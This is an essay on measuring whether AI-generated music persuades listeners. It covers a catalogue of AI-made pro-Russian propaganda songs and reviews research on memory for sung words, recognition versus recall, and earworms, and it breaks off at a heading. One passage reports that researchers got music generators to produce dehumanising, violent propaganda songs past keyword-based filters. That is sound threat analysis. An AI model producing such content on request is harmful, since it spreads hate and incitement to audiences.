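# Measuring the persuasive power of AI-generated music and audio

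## What would it mean for a generated song to persuade someone?

AI music generators turn a short written request into a finished song, with lyrics, a singing voice and accompaniment. Related programs turn a script into speech. Both are now cheap enough for one person to produce hundreds of recordings, and people already use them in advertising and politics to try to change what listeners think or do. Only experiments can show whether the recordings have that effect, and most experiments on AI persuasion so far have used written text.

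On 2 October 2026, The New York Times reported that hundreds of AI-made songs praising Russian soldiers were circulating on the large streaming services. Главком's *Російська пропаганда отримала новий інструмент* (2026), an account of that story from a Ukrainian news site, describes a catalogue of 981 songs compiled by Terrecon, a Ukrainian organisation that analyses threats and supports the Ukrainian government. Terrecon judged that all 981 carry pro-Russian war propaganda. The songs range from sentimental ballads to heavy rock and are available on Spotify, Apple, YouTube and Deezer. Their lyrics cast Russian soldiers as heroes and Ukrainians as enemies, sometimes with ethnic insults, and present the 2022 invasion as a defence forced on Russia. Most of the songs that Terrecon could date appeared after 2024, once generators such as Suno and Udio had spread.

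Terrecon also tried to make such songs itself. Its researchers asked Suno, Udio, Google Flow Music and Mureka, a Singaporean service, for songs in Russian and English with pro-Russian narratives, dehumanising language and calls to violence. The services refused some requests but fulfilled others, and the researchers uploaded the resulting songs to YouTube Music and SoundCloud. Terrecon concluded that the filters reacted mostly to particular forbidden words and little to the meaning of a request.

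Главком reports that nobody has established how directly the Russian authorities were involved in making or spreading the songs in this catalogue, though an official of Moscow's Internet Development Institute, which is under sanctions, said in September that it had supported more than 350 artistic projects about the war. Israelinfo's *ИИ в российских руках наводнил мир «военно-патриотическим» музыкальным хламом*, a short account from an Israeli news site, nevertheless treats the songs as the work of the Russian state. Opponents of the war also make music with AI. Прокопьева's *Я и не скрываю, что это пропаганда". Проект Fertoke против войны* profiles a satirical anti-war project whose author openly calls it propaganda. The word describes what a song's maker is trying to do, so a song can be propaganda without persuading anyone.

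### Reach, and why it is not persuasion

Almost all the evidence on the war songs measures their reach. Terrecon puts total plays in the millions. One of the most popular tracks, a Russian-language rock song made in Suno and set to a video montage, got more than 2 million YouTube views in two years. 24 Канал's *Россия заваливает стриминги ИИ-песнями с антиукраинской пропагандой и прославлением войны* identifies it as an ode to two artillery systems, posted by a user from a settlement near Tyumen in Siberia.

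Persuasion is the difference between what a person thinks or does after hearing a song and what they would have thought or done without it. A play count can't measure that difference. One enthusiast can account for dozens of views, and a song praising artillery probably also attracts people who already supported the war. Even if all 2 million views came from different people who listened to the end, and half of them had been undecided, the count would not show what they thought before or after the song, or what they would have thought if they had spent those minutes on something else.

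The figures for AI music as a whole show a further weakness of play counts on streaming services. The best series comes from Deezer, a French service that runs its own detector on incoming tracks. Deezer (2025) put the share of fully AI-generated tracks among its daily deliveries at roughly 10% in January 2025, 18% in April and 28% by September. In November, Deezer (2025) put it at more than 34%, or over 50,000 tracks a day. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that the share passed half for the first time in July 2026. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

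Other figures in the news are broader. *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (Euronews, 2026) covers tracks released worldwide in July 2026 that used AI, including songs that people made with AI assistance as well as fully generated ones. *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026) adds that submitters had labelled about a third of these tracks as human-made.

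Uploading a song is easy because artists and labels reach Spotify through distributors such as DistroKid and TuneCore, which often pass tracks along without any authentication, as Michigan Public (2025) explained. But in the October release, Wendel put fully generated tracks at only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and added that up to 85% of the streams those tracks received in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody had faked the plays to collect royalties. If fraud still ran at that ceiling, genuine listening to fully generated music would make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams on the service. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so the share may be higher elsewhere.

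Generated songs can reach many people even if they make up a small share of streams. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully generated track in their libraries. In the accompanying survey by the polling company Ipsos, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. The two percentages describe different groups, and Deezer sells its detection technology, so it has some interest in the gap looking wide. Still, the figures make it likely that many people keep generated songs without knowing it, though one track in a library of thousands may have gone unplayed for a year.

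### What a generator produces

A user of Suno or Udio types a description, for example "a cheerful folk song for a town campaign, female singer, acoustic guitar", and receives a complete recording in well under the time it would take to tune the guitar. The user can supply the lyrics or let the system write them. It then generates the singing and the instruments, and the user can ask again with the genre or the singer changed. The results are good enough to sell. DW reported that "Walk My Walk", credited to an act called Breaking Rust and generated from instrumentals to vocals, reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart in mid-November 2025. (Whether listeners can tell such music from the human kind, and whether they care, is a separate matter.)

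The low cost of generating songs matters more to an evaluator than how high they chart. A campaign that once paid for one jingle can now make two hundred, in every genre its voters like, and keep the ones that work. The evaluator first has to define what it means for a jingle to work.

### Remembering, liking, believing and acting

Take an invented case. A town council proposes a two-dollar toll on its old bridge and says the money would pay for night buses. A campaign group generates a song with this chorus:

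*Two dollars at the bridge, and the buses run till dawn.*

A woman who drives across the bridge to work hears the song several times. A week later a researcher finds the following.

| Outcome | How the researcher measures it | Before the song | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | "Write down anything you remember from the song" | n/a | Writes out the chorus |
| Cued recall | "Two dollars at the bridge, and ..." | n/a | Completes the line |
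| Recognition | Picks lines she heard out of a list with new ones mixed in | n/a | Picks correctly |
| Liking for the song | Rating from 0 to 100 | n/a | 80 |
| Belief | "How likely is it that the toll would pay for night buses?", 0 to 100 | 35 | 35 |
| Attitude | "How favourable are you to the toll?", 0 to 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Behaviour | Signs the petition for the toll | No | No |

The listener knows the message by heart and enjoys the tune, which a jingle writer would consider a great success. But she still opposes the toll, so the song has completely failed to persuade her.

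Recall means producing remembered material, with a prompt (cued recall) or without one (free recall). Recognition means distinguishing material heard before from new material, and is usually easier than recall. A belief is how true or likely a person thinks a claim is. An attitude is how favourably someone judges a person, thing or policy. Behaviour is what a person does, so stating an intention to sign a petition does not count as signing it.

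Any of these can change without the others. The driver's belief that the toll would fund night buses might rise from 35 to 70, while she still rates the toll at 20 because she has no use for a bus at three in the morning. Or the cheerful tune might raise her attitude towards the scheme by ten points without changing her belief about the buses. She might forget the song but still feel more kindly towards the scheme. She might also sign the petition just because a friend was holding the clipboard. A generated song persuades her if it shifts her attitude, belief or behaviour. Whether she remembers the song is also worth measuring, but remembering it is not in itself persuasion.

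Recognition scores need one correction. A listener who says "yes, I heard that" to every line will recognise all the real ones and learn nothing about her memory in the process. Researchers therefore use sensitivity, or d-prime, which sets the hit rate (yes to old lines) against the false-alarm rate (yes to new ones):

d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who says yes to 80% of old lines and 20% of new ones scores 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.68. Someone who says yes to 90% of both scores zero, despite the higher hit rate.

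### The standard experiment

Most experiments on AI persuasion use text and follow the same design. Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 residents of the town and randomly assigns 500 to a treated group and 500 to a control group. The treated group reads an AI-written argument for the toll, while the control group reads a passage of similar length about something unrelated, such as the history of lighthouses. Everyone then rates the toll from 0 to 100. Because chance decided who read what, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including how many of them drive. If the treated group averages 54 and the control group 50, the argument had an effect of 4 points on the 0 to 100 scale.

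Percentage points are easy to read, but studies use different scales, so researchers convert results into unit-free measures to compare them. The most common is d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's rating lies from the average. If the standard deviation within each group is 25 points, because opinions on a toll vary widely, then d = 4 / 25 = 0.16. If ratings also follow a bell curve, the average treated person sits above about 56% of the control group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. On a question where people nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 4 points would give a d of 0.4, so a large d can reflect either a strong message or a uniform audience.

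The other measure is r, the correlation between exposure and outcome, which runs from −1 to 1. With two groups of equal size it follows from d:

r = d / √(d² + 4)

For d = 0.16, this gives an r of about 0.08. Squaring r shows that about 0.6% of the variation in ratings is associated with having read the argument. An effect of this size would be undetectable in any one resident, but 4 points of average support could matter a good deal in a close referendum.

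### The parts of a song

Replacing the written argument in this design with a song changes several things at once, any of which might affect the listener.

The song's words state the claim about the buses, and they are the only part that a text experiment can test. Lyrics are poorly suited to argument because rhyme and metre limit what the writer can include, and the chorus has no room for the cost of a night bus or the number of cars on the bridge.

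A singer's voice also has an apparent age, sex and accent, and may sound warm or angry. In speech, much of this comes through prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, speed and rhythm of the delivery. A generator can give the same line to a local-sounding grandmother or a teenager, and a listener might trust one of them more.

Melody and rhythm fix each syllable to a pitch and a beat, which could help a listener remember the line or distract them from its meaning. The accompaniment sets a mood and a genre, and genre carries its own associations. For example, a country arrangement and a techno one may suggest different ideas about who supports the toll. Terrecon's catalogue, which ranges from ballads to heavy rock, shows how easily the same political themes can be set to many styles of music.

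Repetition is easy to overlook. If the chorus is sung four times and the driver hears the song on ten mornings, she hears the claim about the buses forty times, whereas a participant in a text experiment usually reads it once. People replay songs for pleasure. Written messages can repeat a claim too, but few people choose to read the same leaflet ten times.

Things that accompany a song but aren't part of it may also influence listeners. The artillery ode on YouTube came with a montage, so if it changed anyone's mind, the pictures may have contributed. A label on the track or the artist's page could also matter.

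Suppose the researcher adds a third group of 500 residents, who hear a three-minute song based on the written argument, and their average rating is 57, 3 points higher than the text group's. The difference might come from the singer, the tune, the guitar or the repeated chorus, or just from the song holding people's attention for three minutes and the text for one.

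## Are sung words remembered better than spoken ones?

People who hear a song several times often recall its words better than people who hear the same words spoken. After one hearing, they usually do no better and sometimes do worse. Singing is much slower than talking, so part or possibly all of the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the tune.

### Slogans, ballads and prose

Yalch (1991) tested the case closest to a campaign jingle. In one experiment, 124 young adults heard the soundtracks of television commercials, with or without a jingle, and then took a cued-recall test and an easier recognition test. *Singing can facilitate foreign language learning* (Ludke, Ferreira and Overy, 2013) reports that the jingle improved cued recall but made no difference to recognition. *Musical Mnemonics in Cognitively Unimpaired Individuals and Individuals with Alzheimer's Dementia* (Derks-Dijkman,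 Schaefer and Kessels, 2023), a review of 37 studies, puts the jingle's advantage at d = 1.21. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who heard a jingle would have outscored about 89% of those who didn't. The review's table lists a gain on both tests, which conflicts with the 2013 paper's account of recognition.

Wallace (1994) used longer texts. Participants heard three verses of an unfamiliar folk ballad five times in a row, then wrote down as much as they could. In the first experiment, with 64 people, those who heard every verse sung to the same melody recalled far more than those who heard the verses spoken (d = 1.11). The advantage was smaller (d = 0.54) when the song was compared with speech in a regular rhythm. This suggests that melody helps recall beyond the effect of rhythm, though only 21 people took part in that comparison.

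Wallace also found conditions in which the advantage disappeared. When 39 people heard a single verse instead of three, those who heard it sung remembered it less well than those who heard it spoken (d = −0.60). In the last experiment, with 48 people, verses sung to one repeated melody were again remembered better than spoken ones (d = 0.83), but verses sung to a different melody each time were remembered less well than spoken ones.

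Calvert and Tart (1993) had 28 young adults learn a prose passage, either sung or spoken, by hearing it once or several times. After one hearing, recall was similar for the two versions (d = 0.17). After repeated hearings, people who had heard the sung version recalled much more, both soon afterwards and in the long term (d = 1.63). The groups were very small, with seven people in each if the 28 were divided evenly among the four conditions. With groups of that size, the data would be compatible with a true benefit of singing after repeated hearings anywhere between about d = 0.4 and 2.8. The single-hearing estimate would be just as imprecise, and compatible with a fairly large benefit.

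The benefit of singing can also appear late, so an immediate test can miss it. Rainey and Larsen (2002) had people learn a list of names, either spoken or sung to a familiar tune, and relearn it a week later. Singing made no significant difference on the first day. A week later, people who had heard the list sung needed fewer attempts to relearn it, with a d of 0.47 for the names of sports players (79 people) and 1.43 for invented names (102 people).

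### How a melody narrows the choice of words

The usual explanation is that a melody limits what the next word can be. Suppose the driver from the bridge example remembers the lyric as far as "and the buses run till ...". The sense of the line allows perhaps eight endings: *dawn*, *four*, *late*, *ten*, *midnight*, *morning*, *sunrise* and *closing*. If she remembers that the tune has one note left, she can rule out the four two-syllable words. If the previous line ended in "lawn", the rhyme leaves only *dawn*. Her chance of guessing correctly rises from one in eight to one in four with the tune, then to certainty with the rhyme, though she has not stored the word itself any more firmly.

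The tune also helps people remember the order of the lines, because its phrases follow a fixed sequence and each one leads to the next and the words that go with it. But this also makes it harder to continue after forgetting a line. In an experiment by Racette and Peretz (2007), people who forgot a line while singing also lost the following line 71% of the time, compared with 55% when reciting.

Much of this help comes from rhyme and metre, which spoken poems also have, rather than from music. In *The Beginnings of Expertise for Ballads* (Rubin, Wallace and Houston, 1993), 14 students with no experience of ballads heard and recalled five of them over five weeks. On their first attempt at the fifth ballad, the students produced one and a half times as many words as on their first attempt at the first, twice as many rhyming words and three times as much of the line structure. They were also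 better than novices at filling gaps in unfamiliar ballads with words of the right number of syllables. They had learned the usual form of ballads and could use it to reconstruct a text they hardly knew.

Purnell-Webb and Speelman (2008), in *Effects of Music on Memory for Text*, tried to separate the effects of rhythm, melody and familiarity. In their first experiment, 100 students learned a four-verse ballad with a familiar or unfamiliar melody, with a familiar or unfamiliar rhythm but no melody, or in plain speech. According to Derks-Dijkman and colleagues, rhythm improved word-for-word recall compared with both plain speech and an unfamiliar melody. A chant might therefore provide much of a jingle's benefit to memory. Wallace's small comparison with rhythmic speech suggests otherwise, and the question is still open.

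These cues help only once the listener knows the tune. Until then, the melody is one more thing to learn and may distract from the words. This would explain Wallace's results. Listeners heard the tune fifteen times when three verses shared one melody and were played five times. They heard each tune only five times when there was a single verse or when each of the three verses had its own melody. Other experiments show a similar pattern. McElhinney and Annett tested recall of lyrics after successive hearings, and Gfeller compared a single rehearsal of multiplication tables with extended rehearsal, in which children also received modelling and cues. The effect sizes below come from Derks-Dijkman and colleagues, and a positive number favours singing.

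| Experiment | Participants | Material | d after one hearing or rehearsal | d after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert and Tart | 28 young adults | Prose | 0.17 | 1.63 |
| McElhinney and Annett | 20 young adults | Lyrics | 0.56 (not significant) | 2.15 |
| Gfeller | 60 children | Multiplication tables | −0.48 | 1.72 |

A songwriter can borrow a well-known tune so that listeners don't have to learn a new one. Of the eight studies in the review that compared familiar with unfamiliar tunes or rhythms, four found that familiarity helped and four found no effect. The words people already associate with a well-known tune may interfere with their memory of the new ones. The more recent *Melodies are not a useful mnemonic cue for immediate word recall* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title for both familiar and unfamiliar melodies.

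So if a campaign uses a music generator to make two hundred jingles with two hundred tunes, and each voter hears a different one every morning, no voter will learn any tune well enough for it to help them remember the words. Using two hundred arrangements of the same tune might avoid the problem, but none of these experiments tested that.

### The extra time in a song

Words take longer to sing than to speak. In the recordings for Racette and Peretz's experiment, an average line took 4.4 seconds to sing and 2.5 seconds to speak. People listening to the song therefore had about 75% more time to take in each line, connect it with the last one and repeat it silently. If they remember a song better than ordinary speech, either the tune or the extra time could be the reason.

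*Music training and rate of presentation as mediators of text and song recall* (Kilgour, Jakobson and Cuddy, 2000) tested whether people still remember sung lyrics better when the sung and spoken versions last equally long. In the first experiment, the durations were not matched, and 78 undergraduates heard lyrics either sung or spoken. Those who heard them sung remembered more, both immediately and after a delay (d = 0.75). The second experiment matched the durations and tested 40 more people. Singing no longer had an advantage, and by the review's calculation people did better with speech (d = −0.81). A third experiment, in which 120 people heard either singing or speech at a slow, medium or fast rate, also found no advantage for singing (d = −0.32).

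Derks-Dijkman and colleagues list only six studies that matched presentation rate or took it into account, and those of Yalch, Wallace, and Calvert and Tart are not among them. Their experiments still show that people can remember a song better than the same words spoken at normal speed. That may be all an advertiser needs to know, because a jingle is already slower than speech. But the experiments don't show that the music was responsible, because speaking the words more slowly might have worked just as well.

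The extra time that singing takes could explain why songs are remembered better than speech, but it can't easily account for everything Wallace found. The single sung verse presumably took longer than the spoken one, but people remembered it less well. Verses with three different melodies presumably took about as long as verses with one, so pace doesn't explain why people remembered the words much better when the melody repeated.

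Ludke and colleagues found that singing helped students learn foreign phrases when the sung and spoken versions took about the same time. They taught 20 Hungarian phrases to 60 English-speaking students, split evenly between normal speech, rhythmic speech and singing. The phrases lasted one to four seconds each, and their average length was almost identical in all three conditions. Over 15 minutes, the students heard each phrase once in English and twice in Hungarian, then repeated the Hungarian aloud. The singing group did best overall, and its lead was statistically significant on the two of five tests that required students to speak Hungarian. The review puts the advantage at d = 0.49.

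Singing helped in three of the six studies that dealt with presentation rate, and all three involved a foreign language. One was by Ludke and colleagues. In another, Good and colleagues spent two weeks teaching an English passage to 38 Spanish-speaking children, and those who learned it as a song still recalled it better six months later. In the third, Ma and colleagues taught Chinese words to 42 adults, who learned them better from singing than from ordinary adult speech, but no better than from the exaggerated speech that people use with babies.

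The other three studies did not find that singing helped. Kilgour and colleagues tested lyrics, and Lehmann and Seufert had 108 students learn six rhymed verses and a refrain. Baird and colleagues found no overall benefit for sentences about everyday tasks, but their healthy participants learned every sentence perfectly, so singing could not have improved their scores.

This difference makes sense because someone who doesn't know a language has to work out where one word ends and the next begins, and changes of pitch can mark the boundaries. Schön and colleagues found that people picked out invented words from a continuous stream of syllables more easily when each syllable had its own note. People hearing a jingle in their own language don't need help finding the words, and the experiments that controlled for time give little reason to expect them to remember singing better than speech of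 the same length.

### When people sing the words back

Racette and Peretz used a test that seemed more favorable to song. Previous researchers had mostly asked people to write lyrics down, but people don't usually learn songs for that purpose. Racette and Peretz taught 36 French-speaking students, half of them trained musicians, three unfamiliar songs each, a few lines at a time. Each student sang their responses for one song and spoke them for the other two.

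When the students heard the lines sung and sang them back, they got 60% of the words right. They got 71% when they heard the lines sung but spoke their answers, and 74% when they heard the words spoken over the melody and then spoke them. Having to sing the answers made recall clearly worse, for musicians as well as everyone else, but hearing the words sung rather than spoken made no significant difference. After 20 minutes, the three scores had fallen to 31%, 29% and 40%, and no longer differed significantly.

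Ludke and colleagues object that these songs had complex melodies with little repetition, the kind that Wallace had found unhelpful. The criticism is fair, and a later follow-up supports it. When the experimenters contacted 25 of the students several months later, the students remembered very little. They most often recalled the practice song, which everyone had gone through three times, and 12 of the 25 could still produce some of it.

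Ludke and colleagues also object that the researchers did not match the rates of singing and speech. This matters less, because each spoken line came in the middle of a melody as long as the sung line, so the total time per line was the same. A more serious limitation is that the experiment compared sung words only with words spoken over a melody, and had no group that heard the words without music.

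### How often music helped

Singing improved some aspect of memory in 28 of the 37 studies that Derks-Dijkman and colleagues reviewed. The other nine found no overall benefit. In seven studies (three of the 28 and four of the nine), singing made memory worse in at least one experiment, test or group of participants. In one of these seven, young children remembered their telephone numbers considerably better from prose than from a song (d = −1.24).

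The success rate of 28 in 37 studies, or 76%, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A study counted as a success if singing helped on any one measure, and eight of the 28 found no effect on other measures. Most of the studies were small, and the reviewers did not assess them for risk of bias. They also did not pool the results, because the methods varied too much. Journals tend to prefer positive findings, so the reviewers may never have seen some of the failures. The count makes it likely that singing sometimes helps, but it can't be used to predict the effect of a campaign's next jingle.

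The differences between studies are more useful. Singing helped in 11 of the 12 studies in which participants took part aloud, compared with 17 of the 25 in which they only listened. This suggests that singing is more likely to help people remember words they sing together, such as a football chant, than words they hear in background music. Singing also helped in eight of the nine studies of people with Alzheimer's disease. In one study of older adults without memory problems, it helped only when the music had a positive mood. Silverman and Schwartzberg found that people remembered strings of digits better with a male voice, and with a piano or no accompaniment rather than a guitar. A user of a music generator can change the mood, voice and accompaniment with a few words, but most of the findings rest on one or two experiments with a few dozen people.

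### Recognition and recall can favour different tunes

The answer also depends on the memory test. *The Recall and Recognition of Sonic Logos* reports tests of 1,860 participants on 90 commercial sonic logos, the short melodies that identify brands. The researchers tested recognition of the melodies, and tested recall by having people sing them back. More complex logos were easier to recognise but harder to sing. An unusual leap between notes, for example, may make a melody both more distinctive and harder to sing.

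Across the 90 logos, the ones people recognised best therefore tended to be the ones they sang worst. This negative link disappeared once the researchers put both scores, the melodic features and the context into the same statistical models. The link arose because complexity affects the two scores in opposite directions, not because being easy to recognise in itself makes a logo hard to sing.

A company that generated two hundred audio logos and kept those that people recognized best would end up with more complicated tunes than if it had selected for sung recall, which favors simple ones. Recognition may be enough if customers will hear the logo again in the shop, but a company that wants people to hum it needs recall. Neither score shows whether people know which brand the logo belongs to.

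Recall and recognition of advert content differ in a similar way. In *Recognition Versus Recall as Measures of Television Commercial Forgetting*, Singh, Rothschild and Churchill (1988) showed 205 students news programmes containing commercials for rubbish bags, frozen pie and salad dressing. One, three or six weeks later, the students listed whatever they could remember and then picked the right products, brands and claims from sets of nine. Both scores generally fell with time but were only loosely related. The correlation between recalling the claims and recognising them was 0.25, so one score accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other.

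Listeners' interest in a song may also affect their memory scores. In *Recall, Recognition, and the Measurement of Memory for Print Advertisements*, which covers 95 adverts, recall and recognition behaved as measures of a single kind of memory only when interest in the adverts was held constant. Someone who finds a song fascinating may score higher partly for that reason. If an evaluator reports only one number for "memory", the choice of measure can therefore determine which song ranks best.

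### Half-heard adverts and music as a cue

Participants in most of these experiments listened carefully because they had nothing else to do. People rarely give commercials that much attention. In *Music and memory in advertising*, Alexomanolaki, Loveday and Kennett (2006) came closer to ordinary conditions by showing 95 students an episode of the sitcom *Friends* with a three-minute commercial break. One of the four adverts was for Nescafé, in a version the students did not know. Depending on the group, its soundtrack was a sung jingle, instrumental music, the same music with a voice-over, or sound effects with a voice-over.

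The researchers first tested memory indirectly. They played five seconds of the soundtrack without the voice-over and asked the students to pick the three of twelve words that seemed to go with it, then one of six pictures. Students in the three music groups chose words and pictures connected with the advert more often than those who had heard sound effects. The researchers then asked directly about the product, the brand and the slogan, and found no significant differences between the groups. Almost everyone knew the product and the brand, so music could hardly have raised those scores. Far fewer remembered the slogan, but the jingle did not significantly improve recall of it.

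The researchers conclude that music helps people learn from adverts without conscious effort. But the groups heard different prompts during the test, and cheerful coffee music might suggest "cup" or "child" even to someone who has never seen the advert. The researchers could not rule this out because they did not play the same clips to people who had not seen it.

A tune can also work as a retrieval cue, bringing back memories of an advert long after the listener saw it. Stewart and Punj (1998), in *Effects of Using a Nonverbal (Musical) Cue on Recall and Playback*, tested this about six months into a real campaign, whose commercials showed people using the product to a hard rock soundtrack. They interviewed 745 people by telephone, all of whom planned to buy that type of product. The interviewer first named the product and asked whether they remembered advertising for it, and later played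 ten seconds of the jingle.

When they heard the name, 532 people (71%) said they remembered the advertising. When they heard the jingle, 716 (96%) said they recognised it, including 211 of the 213 who had not remembered any advertising from the name. People were also two to three times as likely to mention the people, places and movement in the commercials after hearing the jingle as after hearing the name. Asking only about the name would have missed much of this, so a test of a generated song should play some of the music as well as ask about it in words.

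The music reminded people of images more than information, but the campaign contained little information, since its only message was that the product was fun to use. The name also came before the jingle in every interview, so people had already been thinking about the advertising when they heard the music. However, a separate check with business students found no significant effect of the order.

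The 96% is harder to trust. People often claim to recognise adverts they can't have seen, as Singh and colleagues point out. Stewart and Punj played only the real jingle, so they had no false-alarm rate and couldn't calculate d-prime. Playing a second jingle that had never been broadcast would have shown how many of the 716 people claimed to recognise something they couldn't have heard.

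## What do earworms show about memory after the music stops?

In the experiments on sung words, researchers asked people to remember something, but music can also come to mind without any effort to recall it. An earworm is music that does this, usually as a short fragment that repeats. Researchers call it involuntary musical imagery. It differs from a hallucination because the person knows that no music is playing.

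A campaign would welcome earworms. If the driver from the bridge example has "and the buses run till dawn" stuck in her head, she is rehearsing the campaign's claim for free, and no streaming service counts it as a play. In experiments, new songs can keep returning to people's minds for days, and people seem to remember a scene better if the music that accompanied it comes back to them. But nobody appears to have tested whether an earworm changes anyone's opinion of its message.

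### How common earworms are and what triggers them

*Involuntary musical imagery as a component of ordinary music cognition* (Liikkanen and Jakubowski, 2020) reviewed 47 studies published before May 2019. In the largest survey, 92% of 11,910 people in Finland said they had earworms at least once a week. When other studies contacted people at random moments, they reported music playing in their heads between 17% and 47% of the time, depending on the study. Most of the evidence comes from Western countries, but *Validation of the Persian Involuntary Musical Imagery Scale* reports that researchers have also tried the standard earworm questionnaire in China and Africa, and it adds data from students in Iran.

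People most often trace an earworm to music they heard recently or repeatedly. Other earworms come from associations (one person got a tune on every trip along a certain road in Blackpool), from moods, or from moments when the mind has little to do. When an experiment includes several songs, the last one is the most likely to come back. In Liikkanen's experiments, the same song became an earworm 9% or 51% of the time, depending on which other songs he presented with it. An evaluator who plays people a single jingle in a quiet room will therefore probably overestimate how often it would return in daily life, where they also hear other music.

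The earworms people report are mostly familiar songs they like, with lyrics, and the fragment usually comes from the chorus. For a campaign, it matters which part of the chorus sticks. The bridge song's chorus contains both the price and the benefit, and if only "two dollars at the bridge" gets stuck in the driver's head, she will spend the afternoon repeating the case against the toll.

A newly generated song is at a disadvantage because nobody knows it. In one experiment by Hyman and colleagues, students reported earworms at a rate of 55% for well-known songs and 17% for unfamiliar ones. Repetition can make up some of the difference. Byron and Fowles played 36 people an unknown track either two or six times, then contacted them about every two hours for three days. Earworms were frequent at first and soon became rarer, but people who had heard the track six times had them much more often.

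Across eight publications on inducing earworms, the success rate ranged from 36% to 100%. Liikkanen and Jakubowski believe that other researchers tried and failed without publishing the result, so the usual rate may be lower.

### Ways of catching an earworm

Questionnaires about past earworms are cheap and can reach thousands of people, but people remember their own thoughts poorly. In a survey by Beaty and colleagues, people estimated that they had music in their heads for more than half their waking hours. When prompted during the day, people reported it on only 17% of the 4,403 forms they completed.

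In a diary study, people write down each earworm when they notice it, so the results depend less on memory and more on how diligently people keep the diary. Halpern and Bartlett ran two diary studies, and the earworms reported in the study with the longer form lasted up to four times as long as those in the other. People who had to answer a page of questions for each earworm may not have bothered to report the short ones.

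Prompting people at random times of day also catches short episodes, if they answer right away. Asking about earworms could set one off, but this may not be a large problem. Floridou and colleagues asked some people directly about earworms and others about their thoughts in general, and similar proportions of the two groups reported an earworm.

Estimates of how long an earworm lasts depend heavily on the method. Moeck and colleagues had people hold down the space bar while the music played in their heads. Episodes averaged less than ten seconds and added up to 44 seconds in five minutes. Two diary studies produced typical durations of 27 and 36 minutes, and survey respondents often say "a few hours". Estimates of how often an earworm repeats a message therefore also depend on the method. If the bridge chorus takes five seconds to sing, 44 seconds would allow about nine silent repetitions,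 and an unbroken 36 minutes would allow more than 400.

Researchers can compare a tapped or sung earworm with the original recording. In *The speed of our mental soundtracks* (2015), Jakubowski, Farrugia and colleagues had 17 people wear a wrist sensor for four days and tap the beat of every earworm. The participants reported 275 earworms. For the 115 with a definitive recording to compare, the tapped speed was off by only 10.8% on average, and it was no less accurate for songs people had not heard for more than a week. The weakness is that participants had to notice the earworm and stop to tap, which might itself keep the tune going. The researchers had also picked people who had earworms several times a day and could tap steadily.

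Evans, Gaeta and Davidenko (2024), in *Absolute pitch in involuntary musical imagery*, sent 30 students six text messages a day for two weeks. The students answered 1,928 of them and reported an earworm in 24% of their answers. For one of the two weeks, they also had to sing or hum any earworm they reported into their phones. None of the students said they had perfect pitch, but 44.7% of the 132 recordings that the researchers could analyse were in exactly the same key as the original song, compared with the 8.3% expected by chance.

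Students reported earworms in about 26% of their answers in the weeks without singing and 22% in the weeks when they had to sing any earworm into a phone. Some of them probably denied having an earworm to avoid singing it. The researchers also had to discard 80 of the 212 earworms that students should have recorded, mostly because files were missing or nobody could identify the tune.

All these methods depend on people noticing their earworms and admitting to them. In 2020, Liikkanen and Jakubowski wrote that nobody had yet shown that researchers could detect an earworm from brain activity. In *Unraveling the Brain Mechanisms of Earworms*, Muntaner Marce and Mas Herrero (2026) found increased activity in one of the brain's hearing pathways during earworms, but scanning a thousand voters for an evaluation would be impractical. A cheaper approach is to look for signs that an earworm is interfering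 with another task.

### What happens after more hearings

Most people remember a phone number for a few seconds by repeating it silently, which is harder to do while silently singing. Some evidence suggests that earworms involve silent singing. For example, Beaman and colleagues found that chewing gum, which keeps the mouth busy, reduced earworms more than tapping a finger did. *The song that never ends* (Killingly and Lacherez, 2023) therefore used memory for digits to look for earworms. If people remember digits less well in the silence after a song, the song may still be playing in their heads.

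The researchers recruited 44 people, with an average age of 21, and made a two-minute loop of the chorus from each of four songs by little-known artists. On the first day, participants memorised strings of digits while ten loops played and in the silence after each one. Every participant heard one loop four times, another three times, another twice and another once, and the researchers varied which loop was played how often. The next day, participants did the digit task in silence, then during and after each of the four loops. The strings were as long as each person could usually manage, between five and eight digits.

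Before any music on the second day, participants got 92% of the strings right. They did significantly worse in the silence after a chorus they had heard four times the day before. Their scores after choruses they had heard one, two or three times did not differ significantly from the silent baseline.

When the researchers combined the scores during and after the music, people tended to make more errors the more often they had heard the song, but this depended on the song. The effect was significant for "Don't Tell" and "Running Away" but not for "Healing" or "Believer". For one of the songs, people did slightly better the more often they had heard it, though that trend could easily be due to chance.

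The experiment makes it plausible that repetition helps a new song stick, but it is too small to show how many hearings a song needs. For each combination of chorus and number of hearings, there were only 11 listeners, who each completed about five strings in the silence afterwards, giving fewer than 60 answers. Killingly and Lacherez urge caution for this reason. Each "hearing" was also a two-minute loop, so four hearings of a 20-second chorus would add up to 24 repetitions, as many as in six plays of a song that repeats its chorus four times.

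The participants' own reports don't match the digit scores. At the end of the study, 68% said that at least one chorus had become an earworm during the second session, and 52% said they had had one between the sessions. But how often they had heard a chorus did not significantly predict whether they named it. The digit task may detect earworms that people don't notice, or it may detect something else, such as a more general distraction by music they recognise.

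Participants also rated the choruses from 0 to 100 on both days.

| Average rating | First day | Second day | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 3 | 37 | Yes |
| Desire to sing along | 30 | 37 | Yes |
| Catchiness | 40 | 43 | No |
| Enjoyment | 34 | 32 | No |

People wanted to sing along with the choruses more than before, even though their enjoyment had not increased. An evaluator who took the urge to sing as a sign of liking would have wrongly concluded that people liked the choruses more.

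### Melodies that stick

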